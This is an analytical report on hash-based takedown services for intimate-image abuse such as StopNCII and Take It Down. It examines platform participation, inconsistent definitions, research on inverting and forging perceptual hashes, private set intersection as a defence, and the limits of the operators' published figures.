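Organisations that hold the original files can hash them again in other formats. The Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, describes one such project in *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. NCMEC and Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection software, rehashed more than 220,000 known abuse videos in formats that Google's and Meta's systems could use. StopNCII cannot do this for the videos already in its bank because it holds only their MD5 hashes, so adopting a better video hash would benefit only new submissions.

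It isn't obvious which video hash the service should adopt. In 2025, Tech Coalition members reported using several shared video hashing tools against CSAM, including Thorn's (15 members), Google's (12) and PhotoDNA for Video (10). Nine had their own systems, and 13 had no video hashing. MD5 is weak, but it at least gives platforms a common format.

### Definitions, thresholds and wrong hashes

Platforms also differ in what they look for. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) compared the rules and reporting forms of seven services between February and May 2026. It found that none of the seven defined consent, and that several did not explicitly define a non-consensual intimate image. Crockett has consulted for StopNCII, among others.

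These differences can determine what happens after a match. StopNCII accepts pictures of people in underwear. Meta's rules, as Harlan and colleagues describe them, require "nudity or sexual acts", so a moderator reading them strictly could leave a matched underwear picture up on Facebook. Meta also looks for one of three signs that consent was missing: a vengeful caption or other context, confirmation from a source such as the police or the press, or a report from the person depicted. An anonymous hash might count as such a report, but Facebook would have only the submitter's word that she is the person in the picture. X's 2021 policy refers to pictures taken, or apparently taken, without consent, and does not explicitly mention AI-generated ones.

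Harlan and colleagues want the industry to agree on one definition that explicitly includes AI-generated images. They suggest starting from the United Nations Cybercrime Convention, which covers sexual recordings of adults that were private when they were made and that the person shown could reasonably expect to stay private. That wording suits a leaked photograph better than a fake, because a fake doesn't record a private moment.

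Platforms could agree on a threshold more easily, but StopNCII's public guidance and membership pages don't mention a common one. Suppose one platform accepts PDQ matches up to the recommended distance of 31 bits, while another stops at 20 to give its moderators fewer matches to review. A watermarked copy's hash differs from the original's by about 26 bits on average. At that distance, the first platform would catch the copy and the second would miss it, and the victim would have no way of knowing why.

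If a moderator at TikTok opens a match and finds a photograph of a sofa, the other platforms would benefit from knowing that the hash is bad. StopNCII's guidance describes how victims learn of a match, but it does not describe a procedure for one platform to warn the others or get the hash withdrawn. Without one, each company may have to discover the same mistake for itself.

In SWGfL's announcement of November 2025, Cindy Southworth, Meta's head of women's safety, said the company would "soon" start adding hashes to the bank from intimate images and videos it had removed from its own apps. These hashes would be verified, since Meta would already have judged the images to break its rules. They could also protect people who have never heard of StopNCII. But for platforms to treat them differently from a stranger's submission, each hash would need a label showing where it came from.

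### Who pays and who decides

StopNCII relies heavily on donations. Besides Meta, its donors include the Pershing Square Foundation, which made a large early donation, and several companies that use the hashes, such as RedGIFs and Vivastreet. Platforms can join at two levels. *Programme Partners* take part in working groups and help to shape tools and policies, while *Approved Participants* use the hashes and have no wider role. However, StopNCII's own comparison, *How Do You Want to Partner with StopNCII.org?*, lists a role in developing policy for both levels, so it is unclear whether Approved Participants have a say.

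The IWF has a more formal arrangement for CSAM. According to IWF's *Fees*, members pay between about £1,000 and more than £90,000 a year, depending on their sector and size. Under IWF's *How to join*, applicants must have traded for over 12 months and have more than two full-time employees who are not related to each other. The fees give the charity a regular income to fund its analysts, but the conditions keep out very new and very small sites. Companies in the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme exchange hashes, web addresses and account details connected with child abuse. To join, they must pass an application process and sign a legal agreement, according to the *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

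At GIFCT, the industry body for countering terrorist content, member companies supply the hashes. They use shared categories to decide what belongs in the database, and each member makes its own decision about a match, as platforms do with StopNCII. If a GIFCT member or an IWF analyst adds a bad hash, colleagues can ask them about it. But StopNCII deliberately made its contributors impossible to trace, so it has to manage errors without knowing who made them.

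Small sites often lack the engineers to run any of these systems. Three companies that sell safety software, Resolver, Cinder and SafetyKit, give their customers access to StopNCII's hashes, so a site that already uses one of them for moderation can add hash matching without building it. Cinder and SafetyKit also let organisations contribute hashes to the bank. For CSAM, the IWF offers small businesses a matching tool called *Image Intercept*.

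### Google and the other absentees

Google's absence has been the most conspicuous. In April 2024, the company told British lawmakers that it could not yet take part because of "policy and practical concerns about the interoperability of the database". On 17 September 2025, Hunt (2025) wrote in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* that Google would begin using the hashes "over the next few months" to find and remove images that broke its policy. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was still testing the technology and would not immediately appear on the list of partners.

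More than a year later, it is unclear whether matching has begun. Google was not on SWGfL's November 2025 list or among the partners that Harlan and colleagues named in June 2026. Between those dates, *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) announced an easier form for requesting removal. By August 2026, a Google help page described StopNCII as an organisation that "partners with Google", but did not mention hashes. The procedure on that page still starts with the victim giving a name and links to the images, which she has to find herself. After removing those images, Google offers to look for further copies.

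Search engines matter because they also link to sites that haven't joined the scheme. If Google drops a picture from its results, the picture stays on the host site, but far fewer people are likely to find it. Bloomberg found in 2023 that Google Search sent more visitors to websites hosting sexual deepfakes than any other source did. Hash matching would help only with fakes that victims have already hashed.

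SWGfL's November 2025 list has 17 names. It includes Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads, as well as TikTok, Reddit, Snap, X, Bluesky, Bing, Patreon and several adult sites. Telegram, YouTube, 4chan, Discord and Yubo are not on it, although Discord and Yubo gave StopNCII money in March of that year. Yubo was also among the first members of Take It Down. The dating company Bumble joined in December 2022 but is no longer listed, and SWGfL did not explain why in its announcement.

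Even a member platform can't check encrypted messages for matching images. Harlan and colleagues note that Instagram recently removed end-to-end encryption from its messaging, which lets it look for abusive images in more places but somewhat reduces everyone's privacy.

### When the abuse moves elsewhere

Victims need every platform to take part, but each platform has a reason to leave the work of matching uploads and reviewing the results to others, which is a version of the free-rider problem. A platform that stays out may even gain visitors, if people who cannot post an image on Reddit post it there instead. The Free Speech Coalition's *Integrating StopNCII.org Into Your Platform*, written for the American adult industry, acknowledges that the scheme's effectiveness depends on how many platforms take part.

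A victim has no leverage over platforms outside StopNCII. Even if she hashes her picture correctly, the perpetrator can still post it on Telegram, and StopNCII would not find out because it learns of matches only from its members. A blocked upload on Instagram looks like a success in StopNCII's records even if the perpetrator then went to another site.

The scheme still helps when abusers can move to other sites. A man who wants to humiliate his former partner in front of her family needs a service that her family uses, and Facebook and Instagram are members of the scheme. Blocking the pictures there makes his threat much weaker, even if he can still show them to strangers on an obscure forum. The scheme does much less against someone who wants an audience of strangers or trades pictures with other collectors, since almost any site will do.

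Some sites have commercial reasons to join. The Free Speech Coalition tells its members that banks and payment processors look more favourably on platforms that prevent this abuse, which may help explain why so many adult companies are on the list. New laws also encourage sites to join, including British requirements that took effect in September 2026. Neither commercial nor legal pressure has much effect on an anonymous forum that takes no card payments and has no office in the country concerned.

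For an image on a site like that, a victim has to report it, alone or through a helpline. The Revenge Porn Helpline gained trusted flagger status in October 2026, which the charity SWGfL expects will give its reports more authority with platforms. SWGfL is also working with the British Foreign Office on a pilot, described in its *Introducing the Global Clearing Centre*, to help organisations in other countries identify and remove images. Both efforts still depend on someone being willing to remove the image. MrDeepFakes, a forum for people who made and traded sexual deepfakes until it shut down in May 2025, had little reason to join a service that would have blocked its content.

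## What security experiments found, and how hashes could be kept secret

Victim-initiated hashing depends on nobody being able to turn a hash back into a picture. NCMEC tells users of Take It Down that images "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values". Microsoft has described a PhotoDNA hash as "not reversible". If these assurances are wrong, hashing exposes the victim to a new risk, because participating platforms receive her hash even if nobody posts the picture.

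Hash inversion rebuilds an approximation of a picture from its perceptual hash. Nobody can recover an exact copy, because a phone photograph takes up a few million bytes and its PDQ hash takes up 32, so nearly all the detail is lost. But the hash has to keep the broad arrangement of light and dark to match resized copies. A neural network trained on many pictures and their hashes learns which kinds of picture go with which hashes, and fills in the missing detail with whatever is typical. The method fails on the MD5 hashes that StopNCII uses for videos, because similar files have unrelated MD5 hashes.

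### Rebuilding faces from hashes

In 2021, Anish Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* presented pictures that a neural network had rebuilt from PhotoDNA hashes alone. They were 100 pixels square and showed rough faces and body shapes. Athalye chose most of the examples for their quality but added five random ones, and called the results "thumbnail-quality". The results also depended on the training pictures. A network trained only on celebrity portraits tended to produce faces.

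Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tested Take It Down's promise. They inspected the service's web page and confirmed that it used PDQ. They then attacked PDQ, PhotoDNA, Apple's NeuralHash and aHash, a simple method similar to the earlier 16-bit example. For each hash, they trained an image-generating network on 1,000 celebrity portraits from a public collection and tested it on portraits not used in training. To show that the attack did not need expensive hardware, they used a graphics card released in 2015, which took about 86 hours.

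In the examples the researchers printed, the rebuilt portraits resemble the originals in hair colour, hair length, face shape and some of the background. They thought the PhotoDNA results looked best. They also scored each rebuilt picture by hashing both it and the original and measuring the share of bits that matched. They used three different hashes for scoring.

| Hash attacked | Average score with aHash | Average score with NeuralHash | Average score with PDQ | Best score with PDQ |
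|---|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4% | 68.1% | 57.7% | 71.9% |
| PDQ | 65.6% | 59.9% | 54.8% | 69.5% |
| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 72.6% | 53.2% | 67.2% |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 73.9% | 61.3% | 72.7% |

Two unrelated photographs agree on about half of their PDQ bits, so a worthless reconstruction would score around 50%, and probably more for portraits, which resemble one another. The attack on PDQ averaged 54.8%, barely above that. Its best result differs from the original in 78 of 256 bits, so a platform using the recommended threshold of 31 would treat it as a different picture. Hawkes and colleagues argue that even a score near 50% means the network got half of the image's features right, but guessing each bit at random would do as well. They don't report how a picture of a randomly chosen celebrity would score, which would have shown how much of the likeness came from the hash.

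The researchers acknowledge that they tested only celebrity faces. They cite other work in which image generators handled whole bodies equally well, but leave testing whole bodies for later. They also expect that more training pictures and better hardware would bring the rebuilt pictures closer to the originals. The paper reports no test of whether viewers could identify the person in a rebuilt picture, which is probably what a victim would most want to know.

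Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 to say that its assurance was wrong. They had received no reply when they published, and the assurance was still on the site in July 2026. In March 2026, Microsoft was still telling customers in its *PhotoDNA FAQ* that hashed images "cannot be reverse engineered".

That same month, *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function that produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. Earlier attackers had treated PhotoDNA as a black box, putting pictures in and seeing the hashes that came out. A white-box attacker also knows how the function works. The team used that knowledge to recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash. Their attacks, which also included making false matches, ran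 in seconds or minutes on a laptop and nearly always succeeded.

This is better evidence of a leak than the earlier demonstrations because the team worked from the mathematics of the function, whereas a network trained on portraits may draw a plausible face that depends little on the hash. However, rough shapes fall far short of showing an identifiable person. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the team's attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

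### Why another team found hashes safe

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, concluded that hashes protect privacy well enough. They tried to rebuild handwritten digits, celebrity portraits and a varied collection of photographs from their PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash hashes. They failed with the varied photographs and had some success with digits and portraits, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and the rebuilt portraits were too poor for anyone to recognise the person. They explain that digits look much alike, as do portraits, so a neural network can rely on their common form.

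Hawkes and colleagues count a correct hairstyle or face shape as a leak, while Madden and colleagues ask whether the face is recognisable. Hawkes and colleagues trained their network to produce pictures that looked real, while Madden and colleagues trained theirs to minimise the average error per pixel, which tends to produce blur. A sharp face is not necessarily more accurate, since the network may have added details that were not in the original.

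Newer image generators could make this problem worse. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) describes a method that produces high-quality images from hashes computed by neural networks, but it is designed to produce images typical of a category, not to recover a particular photograph. Because 256 bits hold so little information, a better generator might only produce a more convincing picture of the wrong person.

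Intimate images are less uniform than portraits but more uniform than a collection of animals and vehicles. An attacker who knew that a bank held only hashes of intimate images could train a network on similar images. The results would then probably fall between the two that Madden and colleagues obtained.

Despite their opposite conclusions, both teams recovered more information about images from PhotoDNA hashes than from PDQ hashes, which is unsurprising because a PhotoDNA hash is longer, at 1,152 bits. There is now strong evidence that PhotoDNA hashes reveal rough shapes, but only weak evidence that PDQ hashes reveal a recognisable person. StopNCII has distributed PhotoDNA hashes alongside PDQ hashes since 2024.

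An attacker would first need to get the hashes, either through a breach at the charity or any platform that holds the list, or from a dishonest employee. A former partner who already has the picture gains nothing by inverting its hash. StopNCII's hashes carry no names, so inverting one would give the attacker a crude nude picture of a stranger.

An employee who has both the list and a copy of someone's picture can intrude on her privacy without inverting a hash, by hashing the picture, looking it up, and learning that she has reported it.

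### Planted false matches

Two unrelated pictures sometimes match by accident, but people can also make them match on purpose. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs to stand in for a hash bank. They tried to alter 10,000 unrelated pictures so that each matched one of these hashes under NeuralHash, and succeeded with about 91%. Some of the altered pictures had odd patches of colour, but many looked almost normal. Deryck and colleagues succeeded nearly 100% of the time with PhotoDNA.

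Madden and colleagues also tried to create pictures that matched chosen hashes and failed every time. But they allowed only 5,000 queries per picture, limited how much the picture could change, and assumed that the attacker did not know how the hash worked. That assumption no longer holds for PhotoDNA, and it never applied to PDQ, whose code is public.

People who upload lawful pictures could be harmed. A man might post a funny picture that a stranger sent him and lose his account because the platform wrongly identified it as abuse imagery. If the picture matched a hash on a CSAM list, the platform might also report him to the authorities.

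Someone can plant a match by altering an abusive picture to have the same hash as a news photograph. This is a bigger problem for verified banks, because an analyst can correctly judge the picture to be abusive without realising that it has been altered. The technique is largely unnecessary against StopNCII, which accepts unverified hashes.

Human review catches many planted matches, because a moderator who opens a match and finds a dog will leave the picture up. However, Struppek and colleagues warn that large numbers of planted pictures could overwhelm a detection system. Review is much weaker when the planted picture is intimate. Suppose someone alters an adult performer's lawful photograph to match a StopNCII hash, and a fan posts it on a site that allows nudity. The moderator sees a nude woman and a match, and has no source image to compare it with. An organisation that keeps its source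 images could compare the two and see the mistake.

Some matches may get no human review. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* that it had extended matching from Bing to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams. It promises human review "for reported cases", automation "where appropriate" and a way to appeal. Microsoft uses only "validated" StopNCII hashes but does not explain how it validates them. It may mean hashes that a moderator has confirmed after an earlier match. If so, validation would prevent many wrongful removals, but a new upload that someone had altered to match a confirmed hash could still be wrongly removed. Appeals matter more on OneDrive than on Bing because a wrongful removal from OneDrive could take away someone's own file.

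### Defences that alter the hash or the picture

Madden and colleagues suggest protecting hashes from inversion by flipping some of their bits at random. When they flipped 10%, the portraits rebuilt from the hashes looked quite different from the originals. But the flips also make real copies harder to find. Flipping 10% of a PDQ hash changes about 26 bits, most of the 31 that the recommended threshold allows. A small thumbnail normally differs from its original by about 18 bits. With random flips in the stored hash, the average distance would rise to about 40, and the platform would miss the thumbnail unless it loosened the threshold.

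An abuser can also alter a picture slightly so that it looks the same to people but no longer matches its hash. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) presented a defence called DualShield for learned hashes such as NeuralHash, which are computed by a neural network. Before a picture is published, software makes small changes to it so that later copies are harder to disguise. When someone uploads a possible copy, the platform adds random noise to both pictures and compares their hashes. It repeats this many times and uses the majority result.

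The researchers tested eight learned hashes against attacks of three strengths. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on average.

| Defence | Attacker knows how the hash and defence work | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Repeated noisy comparisons only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Comparisons and changes before publication | 11.8% | 1.3% |

The strongest attacks by an informed attacker still succeeded 30.8% of the time, though they visibly damaged the pictures. DualShield also made one hash, SSCD, worse at recognising copies after ordinary edits such as cropping and rotation, raising its miss rate from 0.5% to 23.6%. Another hash, C-PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, with or without the defence, so its perfect resistance to evasion is meaningless. Excluding C-PDQ raises the 11.8% average to 13.5%.

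DualShield could suit an adult performer who sells pictures through a site that keeps the originals. It would do little for someone who uses StopNCII, because she cannot alter a picture that her former partner already has, and the platform cannot add noise to a picture it has never received. Her phone could send the hashes of many noisy versions instead, but this would give more information to anyone trying to invert the hashes. The researchers also did not test PDQ or PhotoDNA.

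### Matching without revealing the hashes

Hawkes and colleagues propose keeping the hashes secret with private set intersection (PSI), a cryptographic protocol that lets two parties learn which items their lists share and nothing about the rest. A platform would learn a victim's hash only if it already held a matching picture.

It would be simpler for the charity to keep the list and have platforms send it the hash of every upload. But this would give the charity information about everything people posted, and anyone who broke into its systems could try to reconstruct the uploads from their hashes.

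The earliest PSI protocol dates from 1986, and a small version needs only school arithmetic. Suppose a victim's phone holds the image hashes 35 and 12, and a platform holds 35, 71 and 88. After each calculation, both parties divide the result by 101 and keep only the remainder. For example, 35³ is 42,875, which leaves a remainder of 51.

1. The phone chooses the secret exponent 3. It raises its own numbers to that power and sends the results, 51 and 11, to the platform.
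2. The platform chooses the secret exponent 7. It raises its own numbers to that power and sends the results, 34, 54 and 56, to the phone.
3. The phone raises those three numbers to the power of 3 and returns 15, 5 and 78 in the same order.
4. The platform raises 51 and 11 to the power of 7, which gives 15 and 29.

The number 15 appears in both sets of results, so the platform knows that its first picture matches. The results match because applying the exponents in either order gives the remainder of 35²¹. For the unmatched picture, the platform receives only the blinded number 11, and it does not know the exponent that would turn 11 back into 12. With numbers this small, it could quickly try every exponent, but real systems use numbers so large that trying them all is impractical.

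PSI does not stop a party from lying about what is on its own list. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) points out that a dishonest participant can add made-up items to find out what the other side holds. So an employee with a copy of a woman's picture could still check whether she had reported it. PSI also does not prevent false matches, whether accidental or planted.

### Why takedown services are a hard case

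The protocol in the example finds only exact matches. If compression had changed the platform's 35 to 34, the final number would have been 99 instead of 15, with no sign that the two pictures were similar. The phone cannot solve this by also sending every nearby hash, because about 10⁴⁰ strings lie within 31 bits of a given PDQ hash.

Hawkes and colleagues note that Instagram stores billions of images and videos. In the example, the platform sends the phone a blinded number for each picture it holds. At 32 bytes per number, a billion pictures would require a 32-gigabyte download for every victim.

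The victim's phone would also have to be available whenever the platform checked for matches. She might hash her picture in March and then delete it, and her former partner might post it in June. SWGfL or NCMEC could run her side of the protocol in the meantime, but the protocol would have to keep the hashes secret from them too. In outsourced PSI, the parties hand most of the work to a server that they do not fully trust. In 2024, Hawkes and colleagues knew of no outsourced protocol designed for lists of very different sizes, and planned to build one.

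Since then, researchers have made progress on individual parts of the problem:

- **Approximate matching.** According to Teague and Cohney (2024), in *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, a 2021 protocol could already tell a server whether a single hash was close to one on its list. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes a working prototype that searches encrypted image hashes for near matches, with a difference of 8 bits as its example of a threshold. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) offers a newer protocol for approximate matching between whole lists.
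- **Lists of very different sizes.** Akhavan Mahdavi, Lukas and colleagues (2023), in *PEPSI*, had already published one protocol for this case. Chielle and Maniatakos (2025), in *Recurrent Private Set Intersection for Unbalanced Databases*, added one for parties that need to compare their lists repeatedly, as a platform with new uploads every day would.
- **Outsourcing.** Two of the original team, Hawkes and Weinert (2026), in *SoK*, compared 20 outsourced protocols on 12 properties and found that they lag behind ordinary PSI in several respects.

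None of these projects appears to combine all three parts in a system that a takedown service could use. Outsourcing also raises a question of trust. *Delegated multi-party private set intersections from extendable output functions* proposes a fast protocol that reveals to the server how many items match, and questions whether the usual assumptions about who will cooperate with whom are realistic. The same doubt would apply to StopNCII if its security depended on SWGfL and Meta never pooling what they knew. Meta helped to fund and build the service, so victims might reasonably ask for more than a promise that the two would keep their information separate.

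StopNCII and Take It Down still give platforms the hashes themselves. A simpler precaution would be to give PhotoDNA hashes, which reveal more about the original images, only to platforms that cannot use PDQ, so that fewer companies hold them.

### Checking a list that nobody can see

Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to check iCloud photographs would have used PSI on a very large scale. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that the protocol would have compared hashes of known abuse images with hashes of the photographs on a user's device. Apple added a threshold to ordinary PSI. Its server could count the matching photographs, but would receive the information attached to them only if the count passed a set limit.

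According to Hawkes and colleagues, the backlash was mostly about what was on the list, not the cryptography. Users could not inspect the encrypted hashes, so a government could press Apple or NCMEC to add pictures unrelated to child abuse, such as those shared by a political movement. In August 2023, Apple said the plan was "not practically possible to implement" without endangering users' security and privacy. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed what it is for.

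Hash takedown is less intrusive than searching people's phones, because platforms check what people post on their services. But StopNCII's list is already difficult to audit, and hiding the hashes would make it harder.

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) proposed ways to audit a hash list without publishing it. Their protocols let outside organisations certify that they approve the list, let its operator prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and eventually notify users whose content matched by mistake. In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023) described protocols designed at Google with a similar aim, for checking files and web addresses against a secret blocklist.

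Certification would suit the IWF, whose analysts look at each picture, but it would mean little for StopNCII, because an outside organisation could inspect only hashes. Proof that a picture is not on the list would be more useful, because a newspaper could confirm that nobody had added one of its photographs. But such a service would need strict limits, because if a man asked for proof about a picture of his former partner and the operator could not provide it, he would know that she had reported him or feared that he would post it. Notifying users after a false match would carry less risk, and platforms could do it without new cryptography.

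### Whether to hash a picture that nobody has posted

Hawkes and colleagues advise people to think carefully before using the current services. They suggest that people report only pictures that are already online or that they have serious reason to believe someone will soon post on a participating platform. Otherwise, they argue, exposing the hash might do more harm than good. The services advise the opposite. StopNCII's *FAQ* recommends that anyone who has received a threat or is merely worried open a case, and NCMEC invites people to use its service even if they do not know whether anyone has shared their picture.

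The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. A boy whose blackmailer threatens to post a nude picture has serious reason to expect that it will be posted, so he can use Take It Down even under the cautious advice. He also has the most to gain, since there is still time to block the first posting. A woman whose picture has never left her phone gains little from hashing it, since nobody else has a copy to post.

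The difficult case is a woman whose former partner has the picture but has not threatened her. He may post it without warning if she waits for a threat, but hashing it now would give platforms a hash from which someone might one day rebuild a crude version of the picture. None of these experiments involved a real hash bank, and none showed that an intimate image rebuilt from its hash would identify the person in it. The harm from a first posting is much better documented. On this evidence, hashing now seems the better choice if she has any particular reason to distrust him.

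That judgement could change if inversion improves, and she could not fully reverse her decision, because withdrawing her case would not retrieve stolen copies of the hash. In a talk summary published by the University of Surrey, the researchers themselves stress the value of reporting pictures before anyone posts them, and present PSI as a way to make this safer.

She also needs accurate information to make the choice. Hawkes and colleagues found that Take It Down's longer explanation of how the service works disappeared from the screen after about 15 seconds, and in its answer about reverse engineering, NCMEC tells her that there is no risk. NCMEC could correct this without changing its technology, by saying that nobody can recover the original file from the hash but that someone who obtained the hash might be able to rebuild a rough likeness.

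## What the operators' own figures show

The organisations behind the hash services publish how many people use the services, but much less about what happens to the images afterwards. SWGfL publishes new totals for StopNCII on its anniversary each year, as in *Continuing the Global Efforts to Prevent Non-Consensual Intimate Image Sharing* (2023) and *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online*. NCMEC gives yearly figures for Take It Down, including in *2023 Reports by ESP* (2024) and the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and the IWF covers Report Remove in its *Analysis of Report Remove*. A few platforms have also published their own figures.

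| Service | Period | Use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | Launch to November 2023 | 182,000 adults with cases; 434,000 hashes | – |
| StopNCII | Launch to November 2024 | 1 million hashes | – |
| StopNCII | Launch to August 2025 | 743,449 cases; 1,850,816 hashes | 37,772 confirmed matches |
| StopNCII | Launch to November 2025 | 785,000 cases; 2 million images | – |
| Take It Down | 2023 | 48,253 reports | – |
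| Take It Down | 2025 | 130,000 submissions; 273,000 hashes | – |
| Report Remove | 2025 | 1,894 reports | 1,175 reports acted on, with 2,963 images and 509 videos judged illegal |
| Bing | March to August 2024 | – | 268,899 images acted on through StopNCII |
| OnlyFans | First weeks of use | – | Dozens of attempted uploads blocked |
| Reddit | January to June 2023 | – | 152,000 items removed, found by any method |

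StopNCII's bank grew more than fourfold in two years. Take It Down has also grown quickly. An earlier report by the Houston television station ABC13, *National nonprofit continues helping teens scrub deepfakes or nonconsensual explicit images*, put Take It Down's total since launch at 227,000 hashes, and the service added more than that in 2025.

These increases are a poor guide to how much abuse takes place, because publicity also leads people to report. Reports to Report Remove rose by 66% in 2025, and the IWF thinks its work with police forces and schools probably contributed. The IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* also links a 77% rise to an awareness campaign.

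### Cases, hashes and matches

StopNCII doesn't collect names, so SWGfL cannot know how many people have created cases, though it wrote in 2023 that 182,000 adults had. Each case holds up to 20 files, so a woman with 45 pictures needs three cases and would look like three people. NCMEC similarly writes in its *2025 Impact Report* that each Take It Down submission represents a young person. Report Remove can count people more reliably because its users sign in through a Childline account. The IWF puts their number at over 4,000 since June 2021.

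SWGfL also uses "images" and "hashes" interchangeably. Its 2024 headline refers to a million images, but the milestone described in the announcement is a count of hashes. Someone who hashes both an original photograph and the compressed copy she sent on WhatsApp adds two hashes for one picture. Since 2024, StopNCII has also computed both a PDQ and a PhotoDNA hash for each new photograph. If SWGfL counts the two separately, the number of pictures is well below 2 million. The total will become harder to interpret once Meta adds hashes of images it has removed, because it will then include hashes that victims did not submit.

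The number of matches, 37,772, is the most informative figure for StopNCII. SWGfL counts a match only if the platform confirmed that the upload broke its rules and blocked it. The count therefore excludes accidental matches that a moderator recognised, but it can include mistakes about consent. Calculating a false match rate would also require the number of matches that moderators rejected.

Report Remove's analysts acted on 62% of reports in 2025, which gives some indication of how many submissions a reviewer would accept. Many of the others probably did not meet the legal standard, although the IWF does not break down the reasons. The rate for StopNCII could be quite different, because adults submit under broader criteria.

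Bing's figure is about seven times SWGfL's total for all platforms a year later, so Microsoft and SWGfL cannot be counting the same thing. Microsoft had tested StopNCII's hashes in Bing since March 2024, before the September start that Bloomberg reported. It may have counted every copy of a picture in Bing's index, including copies on sites outside the scheme. SWGfL counts uploads that platforms blocked before publication, which would leave out search results. Platforms may also not report every match to SWGfL. OnlyFans built its system to find matches first and to send the results back in a second phase, so a company can use the hashes before it reports anything.

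Reddit's 152,000 removals also exceed SWGfL's total, but they include everything Reddit classed as non-consensual intimate media. Most came from automated detection, which includes Reddit's own tools as well as StopNCII's hashes. Eight other companies, including Meta, TikTok and Snap, contributed statements to SWGfL's 2024 announcement, but none gave a number of matches.

### Hashes that never match

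By August 2025, SWGfL had recorded one confirmed match for every 49 hashes. Several uploads can match the same hash, so at most 2% of the hashes had led to a recorded block. These figures do not show how many of the other hashes were useful or kept images offline.

Suppose a man threatens to post a picture of his former partner, and she hashes it and tells him so. If he gives up, the scheme has worked but records nothing. It also records nothing if he was bluffing, if he posts the picture on Telegram, or if he crops it and Instagram's software misses it. Her case looks the same in the figures whether nobody has seen the picture or thousands have.

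Blackmailers may often be bluffing. About a third of the reports that the IWF acted on in 2025 (394) mentioned sexual extortion. A criminal who threatens many boys at once may gain little by posting a picture after a boy has paid or stopped replying. If no match is found afterwards, it is therefore hard to tell whether the boy's hash protected him.

Some hashes without a match today will have one later, because an abuser may wait years before posting a picture. About half of the 2 million hashes were less than a year old in November 2025.

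### What a proper estimate would need

An estimate of the harm prevented would start with the number of attempts to post hashed images anywhere, including on sites that do not use the hashes. It would also need the share of those attempts made on participating platforms, the share of those that the software matched, and the share of matches that the platforms confirmed. It would then subtract images that a platform blocked but the perpetrator later posted elsewhere.

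The Revenge Porn Helpline's records help estimate the share of images posted on participating platforms. In the *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, Sophie Mortimer, SWGfL's head of support services, lists where people had shared clients' images that year. Public posts on Facebook and Instagram, together with X, TikTok, Snapchat and Reddit, made up about a third of the locations. General pornography sites made up another 26.8%. Some of those sites use StopNCII's hashes, so the share on participating platforms could be from a third to nearly 60%, leaving private messages aside. The true share of attempts may be higher, because the helpline doesn't see the images that platforms blocked.

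The example below takes the low end of that range. All the other rates are invented.

| Step | Rate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to post hashed images anywhere | – | 1,000 |
| Attempts on participating platforms | 33% | 330 |
| Attempts that the software matches | 80% | 264 |
| Matches that platforms confirm and block | 95% | 251 |
| Blocked images not posted elsewhere instead | 75% | 188 |

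In this example, SWGfL's count of confirmed matches corresponds to the 251. It overstates the number of images kept offline, which is 188, and omits the 749 attempts that succeeded at the start.

If these rates applied to StopNCII, its 37,772 confirmed matches would imply about 150,000 attempts, of which the scheme stopped one in four. If instead 60% of attempts were on participating platforms and the software matched 95% of those, the same number of matches would imply about 70,000 attempts, of which the scheme stopped slightly over half. The published figure alone therefore doesn't show what share of attempts the scheme stops.

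The estimate also has to account for how long an image would have stayed up. If each of the 188 images would otherwise have been online for ten days, blocking them at upload avoids 1,880 days of exposure. If the software finds them only after two days, it still avoids 1,504 days, but most of the harm could occur in those first two days if that is when the victim's family and colleagues see the picture. The estimate also has to account for what the platform would have done anyway. A StopNCII match adds almost nothing if Reddit's own software would have caught the image in a minute.

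The number of attempts is the hardest figure to obtain. David Wright, SWGfL's chief executive, said in a September 2026 Ofcom announcement that over 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year. To estimate this, SWGfL multiplied the UK's 26 million adult women by the 8.3% who experience gender-based violence in a year, according to a police estimate, and by the 17% of those victims who experience intimate image abuse, according to the charity Refuge. It then multiplied the result by the helpline's average of 8.6 images per woman to get about 3.2 million images a year.

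If that is roughly right, StopNCII's worldwide total after four years is smaller than one year's abuse in Britain. However, the two percentages come from different sources, which may define a victim differently, and women who contact a helpline may have more images online than others. The estimate also covers victims and images, not attempts to post the images, and it does not show how many of the images had been hashed.

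### The helpline's 94% removal rate

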